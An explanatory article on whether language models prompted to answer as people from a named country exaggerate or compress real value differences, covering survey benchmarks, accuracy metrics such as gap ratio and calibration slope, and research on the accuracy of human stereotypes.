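# Do culturally prompted language models exaggerate real value differences between groups?

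## What is cultural prompting, and what is it compared with?

Cultural prompting means telling a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to answer a question as people from a named country or culture would, or to estimate how they would answer. Some people use it to move a model away from its default outlook, which tends to resemble that of Western countries. Others, mostly social scientists, use it as a cheap substitute for survey respondents. Both uses depend on how accurately the model represents differences between countries, which researchers check against surveys of real people.

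Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a large international study of attitudes, ask people to rate divorce on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). A researcher can put the same question to a model twice, telling it to answer once as a person from Sweden and once as a person from Nigeria. Suppose it answers 9 for Sweden and 2 for Nigeria, a difference of 7 points. In survey data cataloged by the International Household Survey Network (IHSN), the average answer is 8.4 in Sweden (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6*, 2021) and 2.7 in Nigeria (IHSN, *World Values Survey 2012, Wave 6*, 2021), a difference of about 5.7 points. These averages are not weighted to make the samples resemble the populations. Compared with them, the model put the countries in the right order but exaggerated the difference. If it had answered 7 and 4, it would have understated the difference.

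The Swedish–Nigerian difference was still there in 2017–18, when 79% of Swedes and 5% of Nigerians found divorce justifiable. These figures come from King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023), which counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable".

A value gap is the difference between two groups' average answers to the same value question. A model exaggerates the gap when it gets the direction right but the size too large, and compresses it when the size is too small. Whether a study finds exaggeration or compression can depend on exactly what the researchers asked the model for.

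### Three ways of asking

The most familiar request is for an average person's answer. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) told the model "You are an average human being born in" a country and living there, and then gave it a survey question. This request is easy to make but ambiguous, because a typical person's answer can differ from the average of everyone's answers. The Swedish average was 8.4, which no individual could choose. The most common Swedish answer in the 2011 data was 10, chosen by 55% of respondents, and the most common Nigerian answer in 2012 was 1, chosen by 48%. A model with perfect information about both sets of answers that always gave the most common one would answer 10 for Sweden and 1 for Nigeria. Its gap of 9 points would exaggerate the 5.7-point difference between the averages, even though it gave the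 correct typical answer for each country.

Asking for an estimate avoids this problem. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had models predict the average rating that survey participants in each of 90 societies would give to 150 everyday scenarios, such as someone reading a newspaper in a particular situation. A model could answer 8.4 here, since its answer, like the survey figure, is a group average. The researchers also tried a more direct prompt on some of the scenarios, which didn't mention the survey participants and asked only how appropriate the behavior was in the named society.

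An estimate can cover the whole spread of opinion as well as its average. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked models to state a probability for each answer option among a country's adults. They repeated each request ten times, averaged the stated distributions and calculated the mean answer from the result. They decided against asking for a single answer many times and counting the replies, because variation between a model's replies may be unrelated to variation between people. Some models allow a more indirect estimate. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, took sentences of the form "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}" and compared the probabilities a model assigned to them when the judgment was "always justifiable" and when it was "never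 justifiable".

The remaining approach simulates a population by prompting the model to answer as many different people, each with their own description, and averaging the answers. The descriptions usually cover traits like age, gender and education. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) described people's values instead. They sampled real respondents from a country's World Values Survey data, turned each person's answers to core value questions into short written descriptions, and had the model answer other questions as that person, including about divorce.

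Abels and colleagues compared these methods on the same questions in ten countries, including Sweden, and found that the form of the request matters. For most combinations of model and country, value descriptions brought the predicted averages closer to the survey than either a typical-person prompt or demographic descriptions did. But the comparison is not quite fair, because value descriptions already contain information from real people in the country. The model therefore relies much less on its own associations with the country's name. Adding the nationality to the prompt made only a modest difference with value descriptions but a large one with demographic descriptions. Tests with value descriptions mostly measure how well a model predicts some of a person's values from others. Prompts that rely more on the country's name are more useful for judging whether models exaggerate national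 differences.

### The surveys

Studies usually compare the models' answers with the World Values Survey, which grew out of the European Values Study and began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. Its latest completed wave ran from 2017 to 2022. That wave covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026). The topics include religion, politics, family and ethics. Many studies of language models use only the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much weight people put on religion, authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values,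 such as tolerance, gender equality and participation.

The European Social Survey, run every two years in more than twenty countries, includes a short values questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Each of the questionnaire's 21 items describes a person, and respondents say how much that person is like them. Their answers give scores for ten values: conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security. Some people rate everything as important and others hardly anything, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centering the scores when comparing groups. A centered score measures how important a value is to someone relative to their other values.

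Hofstede's dimensions are older and coarser. The Dutch social scientist Geert Hofstede derived the original four from surveys of IBM employees and published them in 1980. They are power distance (how far people accept inequality in power), individualism, masculinity (competition and success over care and quality of life) and uncertainty avoidance. A dimension for long-term orientation came later. Most researchers use a single score per country for each dimension, which makes countries easy to compare but doesn't show how much people within a country differ.

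The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, from moral psychology, measures which kinds of concern underlie people's moral judgments. The current version covers six: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) scores example answers on these six foundations. An answer that forbids divorce because marriage is a holy sacrament scores high on purity and somewhat on authority, while one that allows divorce to spare people needless misery scores only on care. So two countries could rate divorce similarly for different reasons, and this questionnaire might detect the difference where the World Values Survey item would not.

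None of the four measures people's values perfectly, but in each, people in many countries answer the same questions, so their answers can be compared with a model's.

### How the method became standard

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early large test by the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers then put "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?" before the questions, for six countries. The answers changed, and when the prompt named China or Russia, they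 became most similar to opinion in that country.

Durmus and colleagues were wary of this success, and one of their examples shows why. About 31% of Russians, and about as many Americans, called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of less than 1% by default. When prompted to answer as a Russian, it gave "morally unacceptable" 74% and "morally acceptable", the choice of 42% of Russians, only 0.5%. The prompt brought the model closer to Russian opinion over the whole set of questions, but on this one it made the model greatly overstate Russian disapproval, which was about as common among Americans.

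Tao and colleagues then made the idea into something close to a standard procedure. Their 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus* covers five of OpenAI's GPT models and 107 countries and territories. They asked the ten map questions in ten slightly different wordings, placed the average result on the cultural map and measured its straight-line distance from the country's real position. For GPT-4o, naming the country cut the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and brought 71% of countries closer. Jordan's distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but Finland's rose from 0.20 to 2.43, because asking the model to answer as a Finn moved it away from default answers that already nearly matched Finland's.

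*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the same map and distance to test models that anyone can download, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) rebuilds the map for 88 countries with complete data. Liu and colleagues use a different formula and 144 questions, but their scores have the same form. When GPT-5 answered as a member of each country, its score rose from 0.83 to 0.90 out of 1 for China and from 0.88 to 0.91 for Germany.

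### Closeness to each country and the gap between them

All these scores compare one country's simulated answers with the same country's real ones. A model can do well for both China and Germany and still get the difference between them wrong. Here are three invented models for the divorce example, each exactly one point off for both Sweden and Nigeria.

| | Sweden | Nigeria | Error for each country | Gap |
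|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 8.4 | 2.7 | | 5.7 |
| Model A | 7.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Model B | 9.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Model C | 9.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |

All three models get the same closeness score, but model A shrinks the gap between the countries by about a third, model B exaggerates it by about a third, and model C gets it exactly right but makes both countries look too permissive. The score misses these differences because it ignores the direction of each error, which determines how the gap changes.

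The same thing happens with real results. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o's default position was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, so the real Finland and Jordan must be between 3.9 and 4.3 apart. When the prompt named the country, the simulated Finland was 2.43 from the real one and the simulated Jordan was 0.36 from the real one. The two simulated countries could therefore be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.1 apart. So a lower average distance isn't, by itself, evidence that a model has started or stopped exaggerating cultural differences.

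### Variation between countries and within them

So far this section has described each country with a single number, but Swedes and Nigerians also disagree among themselves about divorce. In the IHSN data, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter around their average, is 2.3 points in both countries. About a fifth of the Nigerians answered 5 or higher, and about 15% of the Swedes answered 5 or lower.

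Statisticians split the total variation in a set of answers into variation between groups and variation within them. The explained share is the between-group part as a fraction of the total, and it measures how much of the variation goes with the group a person belongs to. For Swedes and Nigerians on divorce, giving both countries equal weight, it is about 61%. This share is very high because the example is extreme. Of the countries that King's College London compares on this question, Sweden is the most accepting of divorce and Nigeria the least.

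For values in general, the proportions are reversed. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that roughly 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Even that may be too low for individuals, because each data point was a sample average, which hides disagreement within the sample. Hofstede himself, as quoted by Taras and colleagues, found that country accounted for just 4.2% of the variance in individual survey responses. Figures like this probably overstate the variation within countries, because they include the noise from people answering somewhat carelessly and inconsistently.

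Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar view with other instruments. In three large datasets, including one from the World Values Survey, they found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Inglehart and Welzel, however, have argued that on their cultural map the differences between nations are much larger than those within them. Some of this dispute is about what to measure, since answers about divorce or religion differ far more between countries than answers about whether people value independence. But for most values, a person's country is a rather weak predictor of their views.

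A model can also go wrong by understating the variation within each country. If every simulated Swede answers 8 and every simulated Nigerian answers 3, the gap is 5 points, slightly smaller than the real one, so by that measure the model compresses the difference between countries. But country then accounts for all of the variation, compared with 61% among real people, and the simulation leaves out the Nigerians who see nothing wrong with divorce.

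## How is exaggeration of a group difference measured?

Psychologists who study stereotype accuracy faced this problem long before anyone gave survey questions to a language model. They ask people what a group is like, measure the group itself, and compare the two. In this field, a stereotype is any belief about a group's characteristics, true or false. Whoever states the belief is called the judge, and a culturally prompted model can also fill that role.

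In *What Constitutes Evidence of Stereotype Accuracy?*, the psychologist Lee Jussim argues that researchers can check a belief about a population only against data on that population. For example, one Swede who thinks divorce is never justifiable doesn't refute the belief that Swedes on average accept it. Jussim also separates personal stereotypes, which one individual holds, from consensual stereotypes, which most people share. For a model, the closest equivalents are its answer on a single run and its average answer over many runs.

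### Discrepancy and correspondence

Jussim describes two main ways to score how accurately a person judges a group. The first is the discrepancy score, which is the group's judged score minus its measured score. Zero means the judgment is accurate, and a positive score means it is an overestimate. For example, in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), people answered a moral questionnaire as a typical conservative would. Their answers averaged 2.46 for concern about harm, while actual conservatives in the sample averaged 3.43, so the discrepancy is −0.97, an underestimate.

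The second is correspondence, the correlation between the judged and measured scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one rises exactly as the other falls.

A judge can do well on correlation and badly on the size of its errors, or the reverse. Suppose the averages of four countries on the divorce question are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a judge answers 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, but every answer is two points too high. If the averages are instead 5.8, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3, and the judge gives the same four numbers in reverse order, no answer is off by more than half a point, but the correlation is −1.

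Correlation also does not measure the size of differences. If the first judge had answered 3, 4, 5 and 6, halving every gap, the correlation would still have been 1. A model can therefore have a high correlation whether it exaggerates group differences, compresses them or does neither.

Researchers need a cut-off to decide when a discrepancy makes a judgment inaccurate. Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020), in *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, had 300 Pakistani men and women answer a moral questionnaire for themselves and then as a typical member of the other gender. Following Jussim, they counted an average judgment as accurate if it fell within 0.25 standard deviations of the real average, moderately accurate if within 0.5, and inaccurate beyond that. Jussim considers these limits useful in practice but arbitrary.

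The limits can be very loose when groups are similar. In this invented example, a judge rates three countries, X, Y and Z, on four of Schwartz's values. Ratings run from 1 to 6, and higher numbers mean that people find the value more important.

| Value | X measured | X judged | Y measured | Y judged | Z measured | Z judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
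| Self-direction | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Tradition | 3.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Power | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The twelve discrepancies run from −0.3 to +0.5 and average +0.2. If individual answers within each country have a standard deviation of 1 point, six judgments are accurate, six are moderately accurate and none is inaccurate. But the judge puts the countries in the wrong order on benevolence, and ranks Y lowest on power when it is the highest. A judge who knew only the three-country average for each value, and used it for every country, would do better by these limits, with eight accurate judgments and four moderately accurate ones. Most of the real differences are within the margin of error.

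### Where the errors come from

In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a judge's error has several components. He was writing about people who judge other individuals on a set of questions, but countries can replace the individuals, and values can replace the questions. Squaring the discrepancies in the table and adding them up gives 1.24, which divides as follows.

| Component | What the judge gets wrong | Share of the error |
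|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The general level of all the answers | 39% |
| Differential elevation | Which countries score higher across all values | 5% |
| Stereotype accuracy | How the values compare, averaged over the countries | 0% |
| Differential accuracy | Which country is unusually high or low on which value | 56% |

Cronbach's term "stereotype accuracy" is confusing here because it refers to knowing what all the targets have in common. The invented judge knows this perfectly, because its averages for the four values are each exactly 0.2 too high, which leaves the differences between them correct. The judge is weaker at knowing how the countries differ.

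Elevation often reflects only how someone uses a rating scale, but researchers still estimate it separately. *Status-impact assessment*, which compares participants in India and the United States, treats it as the intercept of a regression, which is zero for a judge with perfect elevation accuracy. Centering each country's scores, as GESIS recommends for Schwartz's values, removes both elevation and differential elevation but does not change the 56%.

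Cronbach's components don't show whether the errors make a group look more like its stereotype, or better or worse than it is. Judd and Park (1993), in *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, proposed three forms of inaccuracy that do more of this work:

- Stereotypic inaccuracy is judging a group to be more or less stereotypical than it is. Someone who exaggerates overestimates the traits that people associate with the group and underestimates the traits that run against its image.
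- Valence inaccuracy is judging a group too favorably or too unfavorably across the board.
- Dispersion inaccuracy is misjudging how much the group's members differ from one another.

If every trait that people associate with a group is unflattering, a judge who overestimates those traits could be exaggerating a stereotype, could dislike the group, or could give high ratings to everything. Judd and Park proposed a "full-accuracy design" to separate these explanations. Members of at least two groups judge their own group and the others, and the researchers compare the judgments with data from the groups themselves. The traits have to include flattering and unflattering ones, and for each group some of each kind have to fit its stereotype and some have to contradict it.

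Suppose a judge's average discrepancies for one group come out like this:

| | Flattering traits | Unflattering traits |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the stereotype | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Contradict the stereotype | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Elevation, the average of all four, is +0.1. Traits that fit the stereotype are rated 0.3 too high on average and traits that contradict it 0.1 too low, so stereotypic inaccuracy is 0.4. Flattering traits are also 0.3 too high and unflattering ones 0.1 too low, so valence inaccuracy is 0.4 as well. With only the top row, the judge would seem to exaggerate by 0.3, and we couldn't tell how much of that came from high ratings in general.

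When both groups judge both groups, researchers can also check whether people favor their own. Judd, Park and colleagues (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, used samples of White and African American youth because much earlier work had relied on artificial groups or groups without a long history of conflict. A language model isn't a citizen of any country, so having each group judge both doesn't transfer directly. The mixed list of traits can still be used, but it is harder to build for values because readers differ on whether a high score on tradition is flattering.

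Dispersion inaccuracy is harder to measure. Judd, Ryan and Park (1991), in *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability*, compared people's judgments of how varied a group was with self-ratings from random samples of its members. Whether the judges over- or underestimated the spread depended on how the researchers measured it. Group averages can't reveal this error, so detecting it requires the explained share or a comparison of whole distributions of answers.

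### Knowing a country and knowing how countries differ

Dispositional accuracy is how closely a group's judged profile across many values matches its measured profile. For country X in the first table, it is the correlation between the four judged numbers (5.0, 4.9, 3.7 and 2.9) and the four measured ones (5.1, 4.8, 3.2 and 2.4). The correlation is 0.996 for X, 0.992 for Y and 0.969 for Z. By this measure, the judge seems almost perfectly accurate about all three cultures.

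But a judge who gave all three countries the same average profile would score 0.965, 0.997 and 0.947 without knowing anything about how they differ. All three countries put benevolence first and power last, and about 93% of the variation among the twelve measured averages is between values rather than between countries. Fischer and Schwartz found that real countries also share much of their ranking. A single correlation over all twelve pairs of numbers doesn't help, because it is 0.97 mostly because the judge's numbers reflect that people everywhere care more about benevolence than power.

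Between-group accuracy is how well the judged differences between groups on the same value match the measured ones. To calculate it, the researcher first subtracts the three-country average for each value, separately for measured and judged scores. What remains is how far each country lies above or below the others:

| Value | X measured | X judged | Y measured | Y judged | Z measured | Z judged |
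|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Self-direction | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Tradition | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Power | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The correlation between the measured and judged numbers is now 0.44. Correlating the gaps between every pair of countries, taken in both directions, gives the same result. Calculated separately for each value, the correlations are −1.00 for benevolence, 0.97 for self-direction, 1.00 for tradition and −0.98 for power, and their average is almost zero. The pooled correlation is higher because it gives more weight to tradition and self-direction, where the real differences are largest. Neither method is wrong, but a pooled correlation in one paper can't be compared directly with an averaged correlation in another.

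Both ideas have older names in research on how people judge personality. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls the first profile accuracy and the second trait accuracy, and warns that scores for a single trait are unstable when there are only a few people to judge. Similarly, with only three countries, one changed answer could reverse the sign of a correlation.

Other researchers keep the profile but remove what everyone has in common. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* distinguishes normative accuracy, which comes from knowing the average person's profile, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing how a particular person differs from it. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* isolates the distinctive part by standardizing each trait, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Standardizing the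 measured and judged scores for each value in the table would lower the pooled correlation from 0.44 to about zero, since every value would count equally. It would also give the judged and measured differences the same spread, which would remove any evidence of exaggeration.

The wording of a question can also affect whether people rely more on how common a trait is in a group or on how much the groups differ. In *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes* (Krueger, Hall and colleagues, 2008), students estimated what percentage of women and of men had each of twelve traits, and rated how typical each trait was of one gender. When the question mentioned only that gender, the ratings depended more than twice as strongly on how common the students thought the trait was in that gender as on how much they thought the genders differed. When the question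 asked about women compared with men, or the reverse, the two mattered about equally. Most cultural prompts name one country at a time, so they are closer to the question that mentioned one gender. But the comparative wording didn't make the students see larger differences between the genders, so it isn't obvious that naming two countries would make a model exaggerate.

### The size of the gap

The gap ratio is the judged difference between two groups divided by the measured difference. On self-direction, Y is 0.2 above Z by measurement and 0.3 above in the judge's estimate. The ratio is 1.5, so the judge exaggerates the difference. On tradition, Z is 1.0 above X by measurement but 0.4 above in the judge's estimate. The ratio is 0.4, so the judge compresses the difference.

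The ratio stops being useful when the judge has the direction wrong or there is little real difference. On benevolence, X is 0.2 above Z but the judge puts it 0.4 below, for a ratio of −2. Calling this reversal an exaggeration would suggest that the judge had noticed something real. On power, X and Z are equal, so the ratio is undefined. Something similar happens with real countries. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes research in which Canadians' image of their own national character was virtually the opposite of Americans' image of theirs, but the average personality profiles did not differ when people in each country rated a compatriot they knew well.

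Krueger and colleagues note that people often exaggerate a difference between groups when the true difference is small. This could be partly due to arithmetic. If the real gap is 0.1 and a judge's guesses are typically off by 0.5 in either direction, most of the guessed gaps will be larger than the real one, even if the judge has no tendency to exaggerate.

So averaging gap ratios is a bad idea. The table has twelve gaps between pairs of countries, and the average ratio for the eleven that aren't zero is −0.44, which has no useful interpretation. It is better to count separately how many directions the judge gets right. It gets six of the eleven right, and of those six, only the self-direction gap between Y and Z is exaggerated. The review of gender stereotypes that Kara-Yakoubian (2025) covers in *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* reports both direction and correspondence,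 and finds that people are better at saying which gender is higher on a trait than at estimating by how much.

Researchers can calculate an overall gap ratio by dividing the standard deviation of the judged differences by that of the measured differences. In the table of differences, the standard deviations are 0.20 and 0.26, which gives a ratio of 0.76. By this measure, the judge compresses the differences by about a quarter.

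But the overall ratio doesn't measure whether the differences are assigned to the right countries. A judge who assigned differences of realistic size to countries at random would score a perfect 1. Readers need both the ratio and the correlation to tell whether to believe the judged differences.

### The calibration slope

The calibration slope is the real difference we should expect when the judge puts one country a full point above another. It comes from regressing the measured differences on the judged ones, which means finding the straight line that best predicts the measured differences.

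Call a judged difference *d* and the corresponding measured difference *m*. Both average zero in the table, because each is a distance from the three-country average. The task is to find the number *b* by which to multiply every *d* so that *bd* is as close as possible to *m*. The average squared error is

mean(*m*²) − 2*b* × mean(*dm*) + *b*² × mean(*d*²),

and it is smallest when

*b* = mean(*dm*) / mean(*d*²).

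The correlation *r* is mean(*dm*) divided by the two standard deviations, *s*ₘ for the measured differences and *s*_d for the judged ones. Substituting this gives

*b* = *r* × *s*ₘ × *s*_d / *s*_d² = *r* × *s*ₘ / *s*_d.

The overall gap ratio, *k*, is *s*_d / *s*ₘ, so the slope is simply *r*/*k*.

For the invented judge, *r* is 0.44 and *k* is 0.76, so the slope is 0.58. When this judge estimates a difference of one point, the best guess is that the real difference is 0.58 points. The judged differences are smaller than the real ones on average, but still too large for what the judge knows. Someone whose judgments correlate at 0.44 with reality should judge the differences to be only 44% as large as they really are. Similarly, forecasters with little information about a particular day keep their forecast close to the seasonal average.

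The table shows the same judge with the differences doubled, the same judge with the best correction, and a better-informed judge who is too cautious. The last column gives the squared error as a multiple of the error from assuming that the countries don't differ.

| Judge | *r* | *k* | *r*/*k* | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented judge | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Differences doubled | 0.44 | 1.51 | 0.29 | 1.95 |
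| Differences multiplied by 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Better informed, too cautious | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.28 |

The error exceeds 1 when the slope is below one half. Giving every country the same answer would then be more accurate than using the judged differences. A slope above 1 means that the judge's information supports larger distinctions, so the cautious judge in the last row should increase every difference by half.

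A researcher can also run the regression the other way, predicting judged differences from measured ones. This slope is *r* times *k*, or 0.33 here, and measures how much of a real one-point difference shows up in the judgments. Both slopes can be below 1 at once. This judge misses much of the real difference between countries and also reports differences that aren't there. A researcher would therefore find exaggeration using only the first regression and compression using only the second.

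Sampling error in a survey makes countries look more different than they are. This lowers *r* and *k* by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the slope. The error is usually small for averages anyway. With 1,000 randomly sampled respondents and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, as on the divorce question, it is about 0.07 points. Random variation in a judge's answers does lower the slope, because it increases the spread of the judged differences without making them more accurate. Averaging many answers removes some of this variation. In the gender review, the average correlation with real differences was 0.54 for individuals and 0.77 for the averaged beliefs of everyone in a study. A model that seems to overstate differences on one run might therefore do so less when researchers average several runs.

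The choice of countries also affects the correlation. Adding two countries with values as far apart as Sweden's and Nigeria's tends to raise it, and with it the slope, even if the judge is no better at telling similar countries apart.

Unless the correlation is perfect, no judge can have both a gap ratio of 1 and a slope of 1. Which one to aim for depends on the use. A slope of 1 is better for estimating how Swedes and Nigerians differ, although an uncertain model will then make the countries look too similar. A gap ratio near 1 matters more for simulating a population, which requires differences of a realistic size, but if the correlation is low, many of those differences will be between the wrong countries or on the wrong values.

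## Do people exaggerate value differences between groups?

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport defined a stereotype as "an exaggerated belief associated with a category", and many later psychologists assumed he was right about the exaggeration. When researchers tested this, they found that people do exaggerate differences between political groups. For race and gender, people understate differences about as often as they exaggerate them. For nationalities, people often believe in differences that don't appear in surveys, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

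### Liberals and conservatives

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* provides the most useful evidence of exaggeration. Graham, Nosek and Haidt studied 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take part in psychology research. Each participant completed a random selection of moral questionnaires, some as themselves and some as a typical liberal or conservative. The questionnaires covered harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. One part asked how relevant each of these concerns is to deciding what is right or wrong, and the other asked people to agree or disagree with moral statements.

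Actual liberals averaged 4.00 on the relevance of harm and actual conservatives averaged 3.43, a gap of 0.57. When participants answered as a typical liberal and a typical conservative, the averages were 3.77 and 2.46, a gap of 1.31. The gap ratio (the judged gap divided by the measured one) is 2.3. Participants underestimated both groups, and the judged gap would have been larger if they had underestimated only conservatives.

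The other relevance questions gave similar results. The last column shows the gap between participants who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale.

| Concern | Higher among | Measured gap | Judged gap | Gap ratio | Gap between extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Liberals | 0.57 | 1.31 | 2.3 | 0.88 |
| Fairness | Liberals | 0.67 | 1.57 | 2.3 | 0.89 |
| Loyalty | Conservatives | 0.12 | 0.58 | 4.8 | 0.06 |
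| Authority | Conservatives | 0.43 | 1.05 | 2.4 | 0.77 |
| Purity | Conservatives | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.9 | 0.99 |

The ratio for loyalty means little because the real gap is so close to zero. For the agree-or-disagree statements, the ratios range from 1.5 for purity to 2.4 for loyalty.

Across all ten gaps, judged and measured differences correlate at 0.98, with an overall gap ratio of 1.84 and a calibration slope of 0.53. As a group, participants knew almost perfectly which concerns divide liberals from conservatives, and in which direction, but they judged the differences to be nearly twice as large as measured. Multiplying every judged gap by 0.53 would have removed about 95% of the squared error.

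Someone asked about a "typical" conservative might picture a person who agrees with the whole party line and is therefore more extreme than the average conservative. To account for this, the researchers also compared the judged gap with the gap between self-described extreme liberals and conservatives. The judged gap was larger on all ten measures, so this reading of "typical" can't explain all of the exaggeration. The pattern also held when they took the real scores from a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people.

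The people making the judgments were still volunteers, and more than half of them were liberals, who exaggerated the most overall. On the relevance of harm, liberals judged the gap to be 1.78, moderates 0.97 and conservatives 0.58. If the three groups had counted equally, the ratio for harm would have been 1.9 instead of 2.3. Conservatives judged the gap almost exactly right, but only because they underestimated both sides' concern about harm by similar amounts. On the relevance of purity, conservatives exaggerated slightly more than liberals did.

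People across the political spectrum seem to share roughly the same caricature of each side. Moderates exaggerated too, and both liberals and conservatives judged their own side to be more extreme than it was. Conservatives, for example, underestimated how much other conservatives care about harm and fairness. Hostility between the two sides therefore doesn't explain all of the results.

### Race, gender and the dispute over accuracy

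Graham, Nosek and Haidt report that Clark McCauley's 1995 review of studies on racial, gender, academic, occupational and political stereotypes found only weak support for exaggeration as a general tendency. In one of McCauley's own studies, white students estimated the characteristics of Black students fairly accurately and somewhat understated the differences. Graham and colleagues suggest that people may understate racial differences to avoid appearing prejudiced, while few Americans mind sounding harsh about the other political party. If so, the difference between political and racial stereotypes is partly a difference in what people are willing to report.

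Later reviews reached similar conclusions to McCauley's. *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) summarizes research on racial, ethnic and gender stereotypes in the United States and Canada. The average beliefs of a sample typically correlate with the real differences at 0.70 or higher, and individuals' beliefs at above 0.40. When people misjudge the size of a difference, they are no more likely to exaggerate it than to underestimate it. Political stereotypes are the exception, as people often exaggerate real political differences by half a standard deviation or more.

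The largest body of evidence on a single kind of group is about gender. Alice Eagly and Judith Hall reviewed 57 studies from 1975 to 2021, with 673 comparisons between believed and real differences. According to Kara-Yakoubian, people correctly identified which gender was higher in 85% of the comparisons. They understated differences in cognitive abilities, academic performance and the share of men and women in different jobs, but overstated differences in personality, behavior and social attitudes. Values are more like this second set of traits. People can look up or see for themselves how many nurses are women, but they can't directly observe how much women value tradition, so they may rely more on a general image of women.

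The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian dispute the case for accuracy. They argue that most stereotypes are generic beliefs, which people hold without any particular percentage in mind. For example, people agree that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, even though very few mosquitoes do. On this view, a person's agreement that a group has some trait is weak evidence of how common they think the trait is, and stereotypes of this kind can't be accurate.

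Jussim replied in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. He notes that people can agree that Alaska is cold without thinking it is cold everywhere, every day. He also argues that people have some idea of the real numbers, because more than 50 studies have tested the accuracy of stereotypes and mostly found that people's estimates are related to those numbers.

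I think this reply works for the studies Jussim has in mind, where people give numbers or ratings that researchers can check. It works less well for what people say or write when nobody has asked for an estimate. Someone who can estimate fairly well how many Swedes accept divorce might still just say that Swedes accept it.

Jussim and colleagues also argue that psychologists neglected the question for decades partly because many had political reasons to want stereotypes to be inaccurate. That may explain why the evidence came late, but it has no bearing on whether any particular stereotype is accurate. Jussim himself says the evidence points to inaccuracy in political stereotypes and in beliefs about national character.

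### National character

In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues asked people in 49 cultures to rate their own personality and that of a typical member of their culture. The two sets of ratings didn't match. *National character stereotypes mirror language use* (Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman, 2018) reports that this and related studies found strong, consistent stereotypes of national personality but no reliable personality differences to match them.

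Canada and the United States are the standard example. The questionnaire in Terracciano's study covers 30 narrow traits, scored so that the standard deviation is 10 points. Canadians and Americans differed by less than 2 points on 27 of these traits, and by less than 4 on the other three. Yet people in both countries think of Canadians as much more agreeable than Americans.

Critics have questioned whether average self-ratings are a fair standard. People may judge how punctual they are by comparing themselves with those around them, so a very punctual country could have average scores. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* acknowledges that cultures also differ in how readily people agree with statements, choose extreme answers or present themselves favorably. Some questions don't measure the same thing everywhere. Few people in the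 Philippines said they enjoyed riding roller coasters, probably because roller coasters are rare there and not because Filipinos dislike excitement.

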